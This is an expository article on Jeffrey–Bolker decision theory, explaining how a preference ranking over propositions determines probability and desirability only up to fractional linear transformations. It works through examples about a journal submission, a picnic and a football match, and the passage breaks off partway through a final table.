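# Fractional linear transformations and the trade-off between probability and desirability in Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory

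## Preferences over propositions, and the probabilities and desirabilities behind them

Decision theory studies how a rational agent's beliefs, values and choices fit together. In the version that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, an agent ranks propositions, meaning anything that can be true or false, from most to least welcome. If the ranking meets certain conditions, two functions underlie it. Probability measures how strongly the agent believes each proposition, and desirability measures how good it would be to learn that the proposition is true. Every preference depends on both functions, which raises the question of whether the preferences are enough to determine each one separately. The mathematics of this question centers on fractional linear transformations, functions of the form (ax + b)/(cx + d), which trade a change in probability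 against a matching change in desirability.

Jeffrey set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965; second edition 1983). In *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae*, he attributed the book to his own long labour from 1960 to 1964 and to the "merciful midwifery" of Bolker and the logician Kurt Gödel. Bolker recalls in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that he was hoping to prove theorems about the spaces physicists use in quantum mechanics, but never came close to proving any. He presented the results he did prove in a Harvard dissertation of April 1965 and then in a paper of the same name, *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966). *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) restated the results for readers of philosophy.

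### Preference as a ranking of news

Most propositions are not ours to make true or false, so preferring one to another cannot simply mean choosing it. Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, offer two readings. An agent prefers A to B if she would be more pleased to learn that A is true than that B is, or if she would pick A if, contrary to fact, she could decide which of the two came true. In their example, Eve has just submitted a paper to a journal. She would most like to hear that the journal has accepted it, then that it wants a revision, and least that it has rejected the paper. She may also hope that the editor in charge is Alice rather than Bob, and she could hope so just because papers do better when Alice handles them.

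Jeffrey's propositions are sets of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. "The journal accepts the paper" is the set of all worlds in which it does. "A or B" is the union of the two sets, and the tautology, T, is the set of all worlds. T is true whatever happens, so Eve learns nothing from it, and its desirability is that of her current prospects.

Other decision theories, most notably the one the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, distinguish acts, states and outcomes. The agent chooses acts, has beliefs about states and values outcomes. Jeffrey treats all three as propositions. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains.

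Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives a reason to abandon this division, using one of Savage's own examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp, so how good the swim seems depends on how likely cramp is. If she does get cramp, she might drown, so how bad the cramp seems depends on a further probability. One can usually stop somewhere in practice, but in principle it is hard to find any outcome short of a complete possible world whose value does not depend on beliefs.

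Jeffrey's theory also has the practical advantage of letting an agent describe a decision problem as she sees it. A smoker who wonders whether to quit will naturally think about how long she will live. In Savage's theory, length of life cannot serve as a state, because its probability depends on what she does. She would have to redescribe her problem, perhaps in terms of how her body is disposed to react to smoke. The forum essay *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* defends Jeffrey's approach on similar grounds. It argues that an agent is part of the world she has beliefs about, so the model should include propositions about her own conduct and exclude propositions she is certain are false.

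The drawback is that the agent assigns a probability to each of her own options, much as an onlooker would. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that such probabilities made no sense. James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have since argued that they do, and that deliberation often needs them.

### The desirability rule

Suppose A and B are incompatible, so that they cannot both be true. The desirability of "A or B" is then an average of their desirabilities, weighted by how likely each is:

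V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The weights P(A)/[P(A) + P(B)] and P(B)/[P(A) + P(B)] are the probabilities of A and of B given that one of them is true. The table applies the rule to invented numbers for Eve. Its last column is the product of the two columns before it.

| Proposition | Probability P | Desirability V | Product Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1/4 | 8 | 2 |
| Revision | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 |
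| Rejected | 1/2 | −5 | −5/2 |
| Any of these (T) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If Eve learns only that the journal has not rejected the paper, acceptance and revision are equally likely, and the desirability of the news is (2 + 1/2)/(1/2) = 5. If she learns only that the journal does not want a revision, the verdict is either acceptance or rejection, and rejection is twice as likely. The desirability of this news is (2 − 5/2)/(3/4) = −2/3, slightly below that of her present prospects.

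The same rule gives a value to news about the editor. Suppose Eve believes that Alice and Bob are equally likely to handle the paper, that either would ask for a revision with probability 1/4, and that Alice would accept with probability 3/8 and Bob with probability 1/8. If Eve cares only about the verdict, "Alice has it" has desirability (3/8 × 8) + (1/4 × 2) − (3/8 × 5) = 1.625 and "Bob has it" has desirability −1.625, a difference due entirely to her beliefs about what each editor would decide.

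Desirability in this sense measures how good or bad a proposition would be as news, which can differ from how wise it would be to make it true. Broome illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. If both act nicely, each gets 5, and if both act nastily, each gets 1. If they differ, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one nothing. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident that your twin will do whatever you do, and you care only about your own payoff. Then "I act nicely" has desirability 4.5, and "I act nastily" has 1.6. Yet your niceness is only evidence of hers and does not cause it, and whatever she does, you get more by acting nastily. Many philosophers take such cases to refute the theory as a guide to choice. Broome accepts that this objection may be sound but replies that the theory still works as an account of valuation, since you would be right to be pleased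 to learn that you were going to act nicely. The question of what preferences reveal about belief and value concerns valuation, so it can be studied whichever side is right about choice.

### Desirability as a quotient

Desirabilities do not add up. Acceptance has 8 and revision has 2, but "accepted or revision" has 5. To find a quantity that does add up, multiply both sides of the desirability rule by P(A or B), which for incompatible propositions is P(A) + P(B). The denominator disappears:

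P(A or B)V(A or B) = P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)

Now write Q(A) for the product P(A)V(A), and this becomes

Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B).

Mathematicians call a function that adds up over incompatible pieces in this way a measure. Probability is a measure, and so is Q, except that Q can be negative. Since V = Q/P, desirability is one measure divided by another, which is where the title of Bolker's dissertation comes from. Conversely, if P is any probability that is never zero on a possible proposition and Q is any additive function, then V = Q/P obeys the desirability rule.

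Samet and Schmeidler suggest thinking of Q as the total utility that a proposition provides, where V is the average. Broome regards Q as only a convenient construction. Either way, it makes calculation easier, because the desirability of a complicated disjunction can be found by dividing the sum of its disjuncts' Qs by the sum of their Ps.

### Bolker's axioms

So far we have derived the ranking of propositions from probabilities and desirabilities. Bolker's theorem starts with only the ranking and gives conditions under which there exist a probability and a desirability that reproduce it.

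Some of the conditions apply to the set of propositions. It must form an algebra, which means that whenever A and B belong to it, so do "not A" and "A or B". The algebra must be complete, so that it also contains the disjunction of any collection of incompatible members, however large. And it must be atomless, so that every possible proposition splits into stronger ones. The usual defence of this last condition is that one can always add a coin toss. For example, "the journal accepts the paper" divides into "accepts, and this coin lands heads" and "accepts, and it lands tails". An atomless algebra contains no proposition that picks out a single world. Such propositions were the only candidates for pure outcomes left after the example of the swim, so the desirability of every proposition is now an average over further possibilities. The ranking excludes the contradiction, which is true in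 no world.

The remaining conditions concern the ranking itself.

- **Complete ranking.** The agent can compare any two propositions, and if she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Continuity.** The ranking has no sudden jumps. If a sequence of ever weaker or ever stronger propositions closes in on A, their places in the ranking close in on A's place.
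- **Averaging.** If A and B are incompatible and she prefers A to B, then "A or B" lies strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
- **Impartiality.** A certain test for whether two propositions are equally probable gives the same answer however one carries it out.

Requiring a person to compare every pair of propositions is demanding. It is not obvious that a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Jeffrey answered that her preferences need not be complete, as long as she could complete them without violating the other conditions.

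Averaging is easier to accept. Mixed news is better than the bad part of it and worse than the good part. The axiom is also weaker than the independence axiom, its closest counterpart in other theories, which requires a preference between two lotteries to stay the same when each is mixed with a third at any odds. In Jeffrey's theory, the parts of a disjunction keep the probabilities they already have, so the axiom doesn't involve arbitrary odds. Averaging also implies that every proposition in the ranking has positive probability. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would have the same desirability as A and could not lie strictly between A and B. Bolker advised leaving out of the algebra any proposition to which the agent gives zero probability.

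### The test for equal probability

To explain impartiality, suppose that if the journal asks for a revision, it will set a deadline in either spring or autumn, and that Eve does not mind which, so both have desirability 2. We can find out whether she thinks them equally likely by joining each to something she ranks differently, such as acceptance, and asking which disjunction she prefers.

Suppose she gives "revision, spring" probability 1/12 and "revision, autumn" 1/6. Then "accepted, or revision in spring" has desirability 6.5, and "accepted, or revision in autumn" has 5.6. She prefers the disjunction with the less likely partner, because it leaves more of the weight on acceptance. If each deadline had probability 1/8, both disjunctions would have desirability 6 and she would be indifferent. In general, if A and B both have desirability v, and C is incompatible with them and has desirability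 w, then

V(A or C) = v + (w − v) × P(C)/[P(A) + P(C)],

and the same holds with B in place of A. As long as w differs from v, the two disjunctions come out equal exactly when P(A) = P(B). It makes no difference which C one uses. Rejection would have served as well: with the unequal probabilities, "rejected, or revision in spring" has desirability −4 and "rejected, or revision in autumn" has −3.25. Eve's preference between the disjunctions has turned round, as it should now that the added news is bad, and the verdict that autumn is likelier stands. Impartiality is the requirement that indifference for one such C brings indifference for every other.

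Jeffrey said candidly of this axiom, "The axiom is there because we need it." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that any reasonable person will satisfy it, since someone who finds A and B equally likely has no reason to treat them differently when C changes. This argument is persuasive if the person already has beliefs of the right kind. It is less satisfactory if the axiom is a starting point for deriving her beliefs, because the explanation of the axiom uses the averaging formula that the axiom is supposed to help establish. Broome makes this objection but adds that Savage's theory contains a postulate with the same problem, so the objection gives no reason to prefer Savage's theory.

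The test compares only propositions that the agent ranks equally, so it does not directly give the relative probability of acceptance and rejection, which Eve ranks far apart.

### What the theorem delivers

By Bolker's existence theorem, if an agent's ranking of the possible propositions in a complete atomless algebra satisfies the four conditions, then there are a probability P and a measure Q such that the agent ranks A at least as high as B exactly when Q(A)/P(A) ≥ Q(B)/P(B). Such a P, together with the desirability V = Q/P, is a representing pair for the ranking.

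The proof is hard, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* nobody seems to have written a student-friendly introduction to it. But Bolker's later account shows what each of the two unusual axioms contributes. The quantity xP(A) − Q(A), where x is any number, equals P(A) times x − V(A), so it is zero just when x is the desirability of A. For each fixed x it is a measure, and for each fixed A it increases with x. Averaging, with some continuity assumptions, guarantees a function of x and A with these features, but the function might be much more complicated than xP − Q. Impartiality reduces it to this form. Impartiality holds exactly when all the measures obtained by varying x are combinations of just two.

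Results of this kind are called representation theorems. People have long hoped to use them to derive numerical measures of all an agent's beliefs and values by systematically combining enough of the agent's preferences. We can't observe degrees of belief directly, but preferences seem easier to learn from what people choose or report. For example, if you would rather win a prize on heads than on tails, and the prize is worth the same to you either way, you presumably think heads is more likely.

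John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 shows how far preferences can determine values. If you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, we can find where Bangkok stands between the other two by offering you a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes. We adjust the chances until you are indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If you are indifferent when Cardiff has a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's value is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. That puts Bangkok at 0.75 if Amsterdam is at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or at 4 if Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5. The choice of zero and unit is free, as it is for Celsius and Fahrenheit, and once it is made, the preferences determine every other value.

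Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have stated probabilities, so there were no beliefs to infer from the preferences. Bolker's theorem has to derive both probability and desirability from a ranking that contains no lotteries with adjustable odds. Does that ranking still fix desirability up to the choice of a zero and a unit, and does it fix probability at all?

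## Why the same preferences fit many pairs of probability and desirability

The preference ranking only partly determines probability, and it leaves more of desirability open than the choice of a zero and a unit. One can usually raise the probabilities of welcome propositions, lower those of unwelcome ones and adjust the desirabilities to compensate, without changing any preference. Broome points out that other versions of expected utility theory do not allow the probabilities to change in this way.

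### Sun and rain

Suppose Ada and Ben are planning a picnic. The day will be either sunny or rainy, and they care about nothing else. Ada thinks sun and rain are equally likely, and gives sun a desirability of +1 and rain −1. Ben gives sun a probability of 3/4, with a desirability of 2/3 for sun and −2 for rain. He is more confident of good weather than Ada, but sun would please him less and rain would upset him more.

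Both prefer sun to rain, and for both the present prospects have desirability zero, since (3/4 × 2/3) − (1/4 × 2) = 0. Mixed news is a harder test of whether their preferences agree. The table gives their probabilities and desirabilities for some propositions about the weather and a fair coin, which neither cares about and both regard as unconnected with the weather.

| Proposition | Ada's P | Ada's V | Ben's P | Ben's V | Product Q, for both |
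|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Sun, or rain and heads | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 | 1/4 |
| Sun or rain (T) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain, or sun and heads | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 | −1/4 |
| Rain | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |

Ada and Ben rank the five propositions in the same order. They would rank any other propositions the same way too, as long as they agree on how likely each one is given sun and how likely it is given rain. Call these two conditional probabilities s and r. For "sun, or rain and heads", s is 1 and r is 1/2. Ada's desirability for a proposition is (s − r)/(s + r), and Ben's is 2(s − r)/(3s + r). Both formulas depend only on the ratio of s to r and increase with it, so Ada and Ben always rank propositions in the same order, and their preferences can't be used to distinguish them.

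The last column of the table shows how this can happen. Ben thinks rain is half as likely as Ada does and twice as bad, so the product of probability and desirability is the same for both. He thinks sun is one and a half times as likely as she does and two thirds as good, so that product is also the same.

### Bolker's uniqueness theorem

Bolker worked out exactly which pairs share a ranking in his 1966 paper. Suppose that P and Q represent an agent's ranking of the possible propositions in a complete atomless algebra, and that she is not indifferent between all of them. Then another probability P′ and another measure Q′ represent the same ranking if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

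Q′ = aQ + bP

P′ = cQ + dP

and these conditions hold:

- ad − bc > 0
- cQ(T) + d = 1
- cQ(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every possible proposition A.

Dividing Q′ by P′, and then dividing top and bottom by P, gives the new desirability:

V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d)

This is a fractional linear transformation. Samet and Schmeidler report that it was Gödel who suggested this structure to Jeffrey.

The equation cQ(T) + d = 1 ensures that P′, like any probability function, gives the tautology a probability of 1. Requiring cQ(A) + dP(A) to be positive ensures that P′ gives every possible proposition a positive probability. Since cQ(A) + dP(A) equals P(A) × (cV(A) + d), this requirement also keeps cV(A) + d, the denominator of V′, above zero, so that no desirability becomes infinite or changes sign by passing through infinity.

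The inequality ad − bc > 0 keeps the ranking the right way up. To see this, subtract the new desirability of B from that of A and put the result over a common denominator. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

V′(A) − V′(B) = (ad − bc) × [V(A) − V(B)] / [(cV(A) + d)(cV(B) + d)]

Both factors in the denominator are positive. So if ad − bc is positive too, V′(A) exceeds V′(B) exactly when V(A) exceeds V(B), and the new pair represents the same ranking. If ad − bc were negative, the ranking would be reversed, and if it were zero, every proposition would have the same desirability. This proves the easier half of the theorem, that every permitted change preserves the ranking.

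If c is zero, then d must be 1, and the equations reduce to P′ = P and V′ = aV + b, where a > 0. This is the familiar freedom to choose a zero and a unit for desirability. The theorem adds new transformations only when c is not zero.

The theorem must exclude an agent who is indifferent between all propositions. She gives every proposition the same desirability. Any average of equal numbers is that number, so every probability function represents her ranking equally well, and her preferences contain no information about her beliefs.

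### The normalised form

Four numbers are more than we need to keep track of. Two of them disappear if we always put the zero of desirability at the agent's present prospects, so that V(T) = 0 both before and after the change. Because P(T) = 1, this also makes Q(T) and Q′(T) zero. Now apply the equations to the tautology. Q′(T) = aQ(T) + bP(T) becomes 0 = b, and cQ(T) + d = 1 becomes d = 1. With b = 0 and d = 1, we have

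P′ = P(1 + cV)

V′ = aV/(1 + cV)

Q′ = aQ

The condition ad − bc > 0 now reduces to a > 0, and the condition on probabilities becomes 1 + cV(A) > 0 for every possible A. The number a sets the unit of desirability. The tilt, c, determines how far probability shifts towards propositions better than the agent's present prospects or, if c is negative, towards worse ones. Neutral propositions keep their probabilities.

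Ben's outlook is Ada's transformed with a = 1 and c = 1/2. The factor 1 + cV is 3/2 for sun and 1/2 for rain. Multiplying Ada's probabilities, both 1/2, by these factors gives 3/4 and 1/4, and dividing her desirabilities by them gives 2/3 and −2.

The mathematics gives no reason to treat Ada's pair as the true one and Ben's as a distortion of it, since one could equally well start with Ben. A tilt of −1/2 applied to his numbers multiplies the probability of sun by 1 − (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3 and that of rain by 1 + (1/2 × 2) = 2, which brings both back to 1/2. More generally, successive tilts add if the unit stays the same.

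The main lesson of the theorem is that, once we measure desirability from the agent's present prospects, her preferences fix the product of probability and desirability up to a choice of unit (Q′ = aQ), but do not fix how the product divides into its two factors. The convention about zero matters because two agents with exactly the same outlook could have different products if one put the tautology at 0 and the other put it at 5. Adding 5 to every desirability adds 5P to Q.

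Eve's preferences about her paper show why the product of probability and desirability should be easier to find than its factors. Because Q is additive, the products for two incompatible propositions cancel exactly when the agent is indifferent between their disjunction and the tautology. For Eve, acceptance has a product of 2 and rejection has a product of −5/2. Suppose a spinner with five equal sectors is unconnected with the journal's decision. Eve would be neutral about learning that the journal has accepted her paper, or has rejected it while the spinner landed in one of the first four sectors, because 2 − (4/5 × 5/2) = 0. Her neutrality shows that the product for acceptance is the same size as four fifths of the product for rejection, but not whether rejection is likely and fairly bad or unlikely and dreadful.

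For example, a tilt of 1/10, with the unit unchanged, raises Eve's probability of acceptance from 0.25 to 0.45 and of revision from 0.25 to 0.3, and lowers her probability of rejection from 0.5 to 0.25. Their desirabilities change from 8, 2 and −5 to about 4.4, 1.7 and −10. The products of probability and desirability are still 2, 1/2 and −5/2. Her beliefs about the editor also change. "Alice has it" had probability 1/2 and desirability 1.625, so its probability rises to 1/2 × 1.1625, or about 0.58. With these numbers, Eve would be more hopeful about the journal's verdict and about who is handling the paper, but she would have the same preferences as before.

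Samet and Schmeidler describe this kind of exchange as one between optimism and contentment. In one of their examples, three consequences are equally likely and have utilities 0, 1/2 and 1. Probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 with utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 give the same preferences. We can check this with the normalised form by subtracting 1/2 from each original utility, which gives −1/2, 0 and 1/2, with an average of zero. A tilt of 1 then gives the new probabilities and changes the utilities to −1, 0 and 1/3. Adding 1 to these utilities and then multiplying by 3/4 gives 0, 3/4 and 1.

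The new probabilities are more optimistic because the better of any two consequences has become more likely relative to the worse. The new utilities are more content because there is less to gain at the top. Going from the middle consequence to the best used to be worth as much as going from the worst to the middle, and is now worth a third as much. Samet and Schmeidler prove that, within a family of representing pairs, more optimism always comes with more contentment.

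In *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978), Jeffrey compared the role of Bolker's theorem in his theory to the role of results like Hölder's theorem in the theory of measurement. Hölder's theorem explains, for instance, how we can assign numbers to lengths just by comparing rods and laying them end to end, and why only the unit is left to choose. In the normalised form, Q is like length in this respect, but probability and desirability are not.

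### Why no other pairs will do

The harder half of the theorem is that no pair outside this family represents the ranking. The main idea of the proof is to look at one level of the ranking at a time.

Let P and Q be one representing pair, with desirability V = Q/P, and let P′ and Q′ be any other pair that represents the same ranking. Choose a number u somewhere strictly between the highest and lowest desirabilities. The propositions with V(A) = u are all equally good, so they must also share a desirability under the other pair. Call it u′. Now consider the two measures

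m = uP − Q and m′ = u′P′ − Q′.

Since m(A) is P(A) × (u − V(A)), it is zero if A belongs to the chosen level, positive if A ranks below it and negative if A ranks above it. The same is true of m′. So m and m′ are positive, negative and zero on the same propositions. We need to show that one is a multiple of the other.

Each proposition A can be plotted as a point in a plane, with m(A) as its horizontal coordinate and m′(A) as its vertical one. Because the algebra is atomless, these points form a convex set, by a theorem that A. Liapounoff proved in 1940. This means that the set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. An example with a spinner shows why this is plausible. If A and B are two propositions, then "A and the spinner lands in the first third of the dial, or B and it lands elsewhere" has a third of each of A's coordinates plus two thirds of each of B's, so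 its point lies on the line between theirs. Liapounoff's theorem gives the same result without assuming that there are any spinners.

The theorem also applies to dividing cakes, and Bolker's 1966 paper cites an article on this by Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier. However differently two people value the icing and the cherries, there is a way to cut the cake into two pieces that both consider exactly equal in value.

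Propositions below the chosen level have positive values of both m and m′, so their points lie to the upper right of the origin. Propositions above the level have points to the lower left. A line from any point in the upper right to any point in the lower left crosses the vertical axis, where m is zero. By convexity the crossing point belongs to some proposition, and since m′ is zero whenever m is, the crossing point must be the origin. Every such line therefore passes through the origin, which is possible only if all the points lie on a single line. So m′ = km for some positive number k.

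Repeat the argument at another level v, with its own counterpart v′ and its own multiple l. We now have two equations:

u′P′ − Q′ = k(uP − Q)

v′P′ − Q′ = l(vP − Q)

Subtracting the second from the first removes Q′:

(u′ − v′)P′ = (ku − lv)P − (k − l)Q

Because u and v are different levels of the ranking, u′ and v′ are different numbers, so we can divide by u′ − v′. This gives P′ as a combination of P and Q, and substituting it into either equation shows that Q′ is one too. These are the equations of the theorem. The conditions on a, b, c and d follow because P′ is a probability, it is positive on every possible proposition, and the two pairs rank propositions in the same direction.

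The subtraction also shows that probability can change only because the multiple may vary from one level of the ranking to the next. If k and l were equal, Q would drop out and P′ would have to equal P. In the normalised form, the multiple at level u is a/(1 + cu). For Ada and Ben, it falls from 2 at the level of rain to 2/3 at the level of sun. Bolker makes the same point when he says that the fractional linear transformations supply ways to rescale the function xP − Q.

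The argument and its conclusion both fail if the algebra is not atomless. Suppose that Eve's algebra contained only the three verdicts and their disjunctions. She would then have seven possible propositions to rank, and her original numbers would rank them as follows: accepted, not rejected, revision, the tautology, not revision, not accepted, rejected. If the desirability of a revision rose from 2 to 3, while the probabilities and the desirabilities of the other two verdicts stayed the same, the seven desirabilities would become 8, 5.5, 3, 0.25, about −0.67, about −2.33 and −5, and the ranking would not change. But no transformation in Bolker's family makes this change in desirabilities. Because the probabilities are unchanged, c would have to be 0, so V′ would be aV + b. Keeping 8 and −5 fixed would then require a = 1 and b = 0, which would leave revision at 2.

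A richer algebra would reveal the difference. The proposition "accepted, or rejected and the spinner lands in a certain three sevenths of the dial" has a desirability of exactly 2 on Eve's original numbers, so she would be indifferent between it and a revision. If the desirability of a revision were raised to 3, she would no longer be indifferent. With enough propositions of this kind, any separate adjustment changes some preference, and only coordinated changes to all the probabilities and desirabilities leave every preference intact.

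Broome gives a standard example of an algebra that is rich enough, and remarks that no simpler one exists. Its propositions are sets of points on the line from 0 to 1, and two sets count as the same proposition if they differ only by a set of length zero. We can let the left half of the line be rain and the right half sun, and take Ada's probability for each proposition to be its length. Ben's probability is half the length of the part in the left half plus one and a half times the length of the part in the right half.

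### Propositions as arrows

The family of pairs is easier to picture if we draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin of a graph, with its probability P as the horizontal coordinate and its product Q as the vertical one. If A and B are incompatible, both coordinates add, so we find the arrow for "A or B" by placing the arrow for B at the tip of the arrow for A and drawing a new arrow from the origin to where B's arrow ends. Desirability is Q/P, the slope of the arrow, so the agent prefers whichever proposition has the greater slope.

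Ada's arrow for sun goes from the origin to (1/2, 1/2) and rises at 45 degrees. Her arrow for rain goes to (1/2, −1/2) and falls at 45 degrees. Their sum is the arrow for the tautology, which ends at (1, 0). This illustrates the averaging axiom, because the sum of two arrows always points between them. The tips of all her arrows fill a diamond with corners at the origin, sun, the tautology and rain.

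For Ben, sun is at (3/4, 1/2) and rain at (1/4, −1/2). His diagram is Ada's with each tip moved sideways by half its distance from the horizontal axis, to the right if it is above the axis and to the left if it is below. The tips stay at the same height because Q is the same for both people. The diamond becomes a slanted parallelogram. In the normalised form, a tilt produces this sideways slide, which geometers call a shear.

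A shear changes the slopes of the arrows but keeps them in order. Any other invertible linear transformation of the graph also keeps the slopes in order, as long as it does not produce a mirror image and all the arrows stay to the right of the vertical axis. The determinant ad − bc measures how the transformation changes areas, and it is negative if the result is a mirror image.

Rotation is one such transformation. If we turn all of Ada's arrows clockwise by about 26.6 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 1/2, the tautology leaves the horizontal axis and its horizontal coordinate shrinks. Dividing all the coordinates by this new value restores the tautology's probability to 1. Sun then has probability 3/4 and rain 1/4, as for Ben. The slopes of sun, the tautology and rain are now 1/3, −1/2 and −3. Adding 1/2 to each and multiplying by 4/5 gives Ben's desirabilities, 2/3, 0 and −2. In general,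 a clockwise rotation produces a tilt equal to the tangent of the angle, together with a new zero and a new unit.

A rotation gives a representing pair only if every possible proposition keeps a positive probability. Ada's arrow for rain starts at 45 degrees below the horizontal, so turning it clockwise by another 45 degrees would point it straight down and make the probability of rain zero. Turning it further would make that probability negative. An anticlockwise rotation of 45 degrees would likewise make the probability of sun zero. How far we can turn the diagram therefore depends on how steep its steepest arrows are.

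In 2009, a contributor to an AI alignment forum noticed that mixing probability and utility in different ways can leave the preferences they express unchanged. In a later post on the forum, another contributor drew this picture of propositions as arrows and introduced the name "Jeffrey–Bolker rotation", after Jeffrey and Bolker, who had made a similar observation much earlier. Both contributors also drew philosophical conclusions about how belief and value are related.

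### A plane of measures and a cone

Each point in the diagram of arrows stands for a proposition, but in Bolker's own picture, which Broome also uses, each point stands for a whole measure, such as P or Q, with all the numbers it assigns to propositions. Adding two measures or multiplying a measure by a number gives another measure, so the measures on an algebra form a space, usually with infinitely many dimensions.

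Some of these measures are never negative, and they form a cone that spreads out from the origin, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another measure that is never negative. Every probability function lies in this cone. In the normalised form, Q does not, because Q(A) and Q(not A) add up to zero, so if one is positive the other is negative.

The combinations of P and Q form a plane in this space. By the uniqueness theorem, the P′ and Q′ of every other representing pair lie in the same plane. P′ must also lie inside the cone and assign the tautology 1. The measures in the plane that assign the tautology 1 are those of the form P + cQ, which form a straight line through P. So the possible probabilities are the points on this line inside the cone, and the tilt is the distance from P along the line, in units of Q.

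The plane is easy to draw for Ada and Ben because its measures differ only in the weights they give to sun and rain. Let the weight on sun be the horizontal coordinate and the weight on rain the vertical one. The cone then meets the plane in the quarter where neither weight is negative. Ada's P is at (1/2, 1/2) and her Q is at (1/2, −1/2). Within this quarter, the line through P in the direction of Q runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and passes through Ben's probability at (3/4, 1/4). The endpoints are excluded because (0, 1) makes sun impossible and (1, 0) makes rain impossible.

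Each level of the ranking corresponds to a direction in this plane. As we saw in the proof, the measure uP − Q vanishes on exactly the propositions with desirability u. For Ada, these measures lie on a line from (−1, 0), for the level of rain, to (0, 1), for the level of sun. Ben's lie on a different line, from (−2, 0) to (0, 2/3). But a ray from the origin through the point for any level on Ada's line meets Ben's line at the point for the same level. Ada's and Ben's measures for a given level therefore differ only in their distance from the origin.

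The range of possible probabilities therefore depends on how the plane cuts the cone. If they meet in a wedge, as they do for Ada and Ben, the line of possible probabilities has some length, and the tilt can vary. Bolker notes that if the plane instead touches the cone along a single ray, the probability is unique and desirability is fixed up to the choice of a zero and a unit. This happens when the agent's desirabilities have no upper or lower bound.

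## How far the probabilities can move, and what stays fixed

Once the zero of desirability is set at the agent's present prospects, the only limit on the tilt c is that 1 + cV(A) must stay positive for every possible proposition A. The range of values c can take therefore depends on how desirable the best and worst propositions in her ranking are.

### The limits on the tilt

Suppose the agent's desirabilities run from −m to M. Both m and M are positive, because an agent who prefers some propositions to others ranks some above the tautology and some below it.

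A positive tilt takes probability away from bad propositions, and the worst ones run out first. Where V(A) is close to −m, the factor 1 + cV(A) is close to 1 − cm, which is positive as long as c is less than 1/m. A negative tilt takes probability away from good propositions, and the same reasoning at the top of the ranking shows that c must be greater than −1/M. So the tilt can be anything in the range

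−1/M < c < 1/m.

The endpoints 1/m and −1/M are sometimes allowed too. A tilt of 1/m is allowed if desirabilities come arbitrarily close to −m without reaching it, because 1 + V(A)/m is then positive for every A. If some proposition has a desirability of exactly −m, that tilt would give it probability zero, which the theorem rules out. Likewise, a tilt of −1/M is allowed exactly when no proposition has desirability M.

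These limits on c also limit each probability. Let v be the desirability of A. If v is positive, P′(A) can range from P(A)(1 − v/M) to P(A)(1 + v/m). If v is negative, the first expression is the upper limit and the second is the lower limit.

For Ada, who cared only about sun and rain, M and m are both 1, and sun and rain reach these bounds. Her tilt c can therefore be any number strictly between −1 and 1, so P′(sun), which equals (1 + c)/2, can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. We can infer from her preferences that she is not certain of the weather, but not how likely she thinks sun is.

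Eve's desirabilities run from −5 for rejection to 8 for acceptance, so her tilt lies between −1/8 and 1/5. The table shows the limits for her probabilities, which she can approach but not reach.

| Proposition | Desirability | Original probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Revision | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.35 |
| Alice has it | 1.625 | 0.5 | about 0.40 | about 0.66 |
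| Rejected | −5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8125 |

The probabilities of acceptance and rejection have the widest ranges. Revision and the news about the editor are closer in desirability to Eve's present prospects, so their probabilities have narrower ranges.

If M and m are both 10, the probability of a proposition with a desirability of 1 can be multiplied only by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1. A probability of 0.5 would stay between 0.45 and 0.55. So the freedom that looked total in Ada's case can be quite small for ordinary news when someone has stronger hopes and fears.

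The limits on the tilt don't depend on how unlikely the extremes are. Suppose we add to Ada's day a one-in-a-million chance of a calamity with desirability −1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of a windfall with desirability 1,000. Her tilt must now lie between −1/1,000 and 1/1,000, so the probability of an otherwise uneventful sunny day is fixed to within about 0.0005 of one half. Ben can no longer share all her preferences, because his tilt of 1/2 would multiply the probability of the calamity by 1 − 500, making it negative. The probability of the calamity itself can still be anything from just above zero to just under two in a million.

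### Which comparisons of likelihood survive

A tilt can also change which of two propositions is more likely. Suppose Carla's football team is playing a cup match. She assigns probability 0.4 to a win in normal time, 0.1 to a win in extra time or on penalties, and 0.5 to a defeat. Either kind of win has desirability 1, a defeat has desirability −1, and she cares about nothing else. The overall desirability of her present prospects is 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0, as the normalised form requires.

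| Proposition | P | V | P′ with c = 1/2 | V′ with c = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in normal time | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| Win later | 0.1 | 1 | 0.15 | 2/3 |
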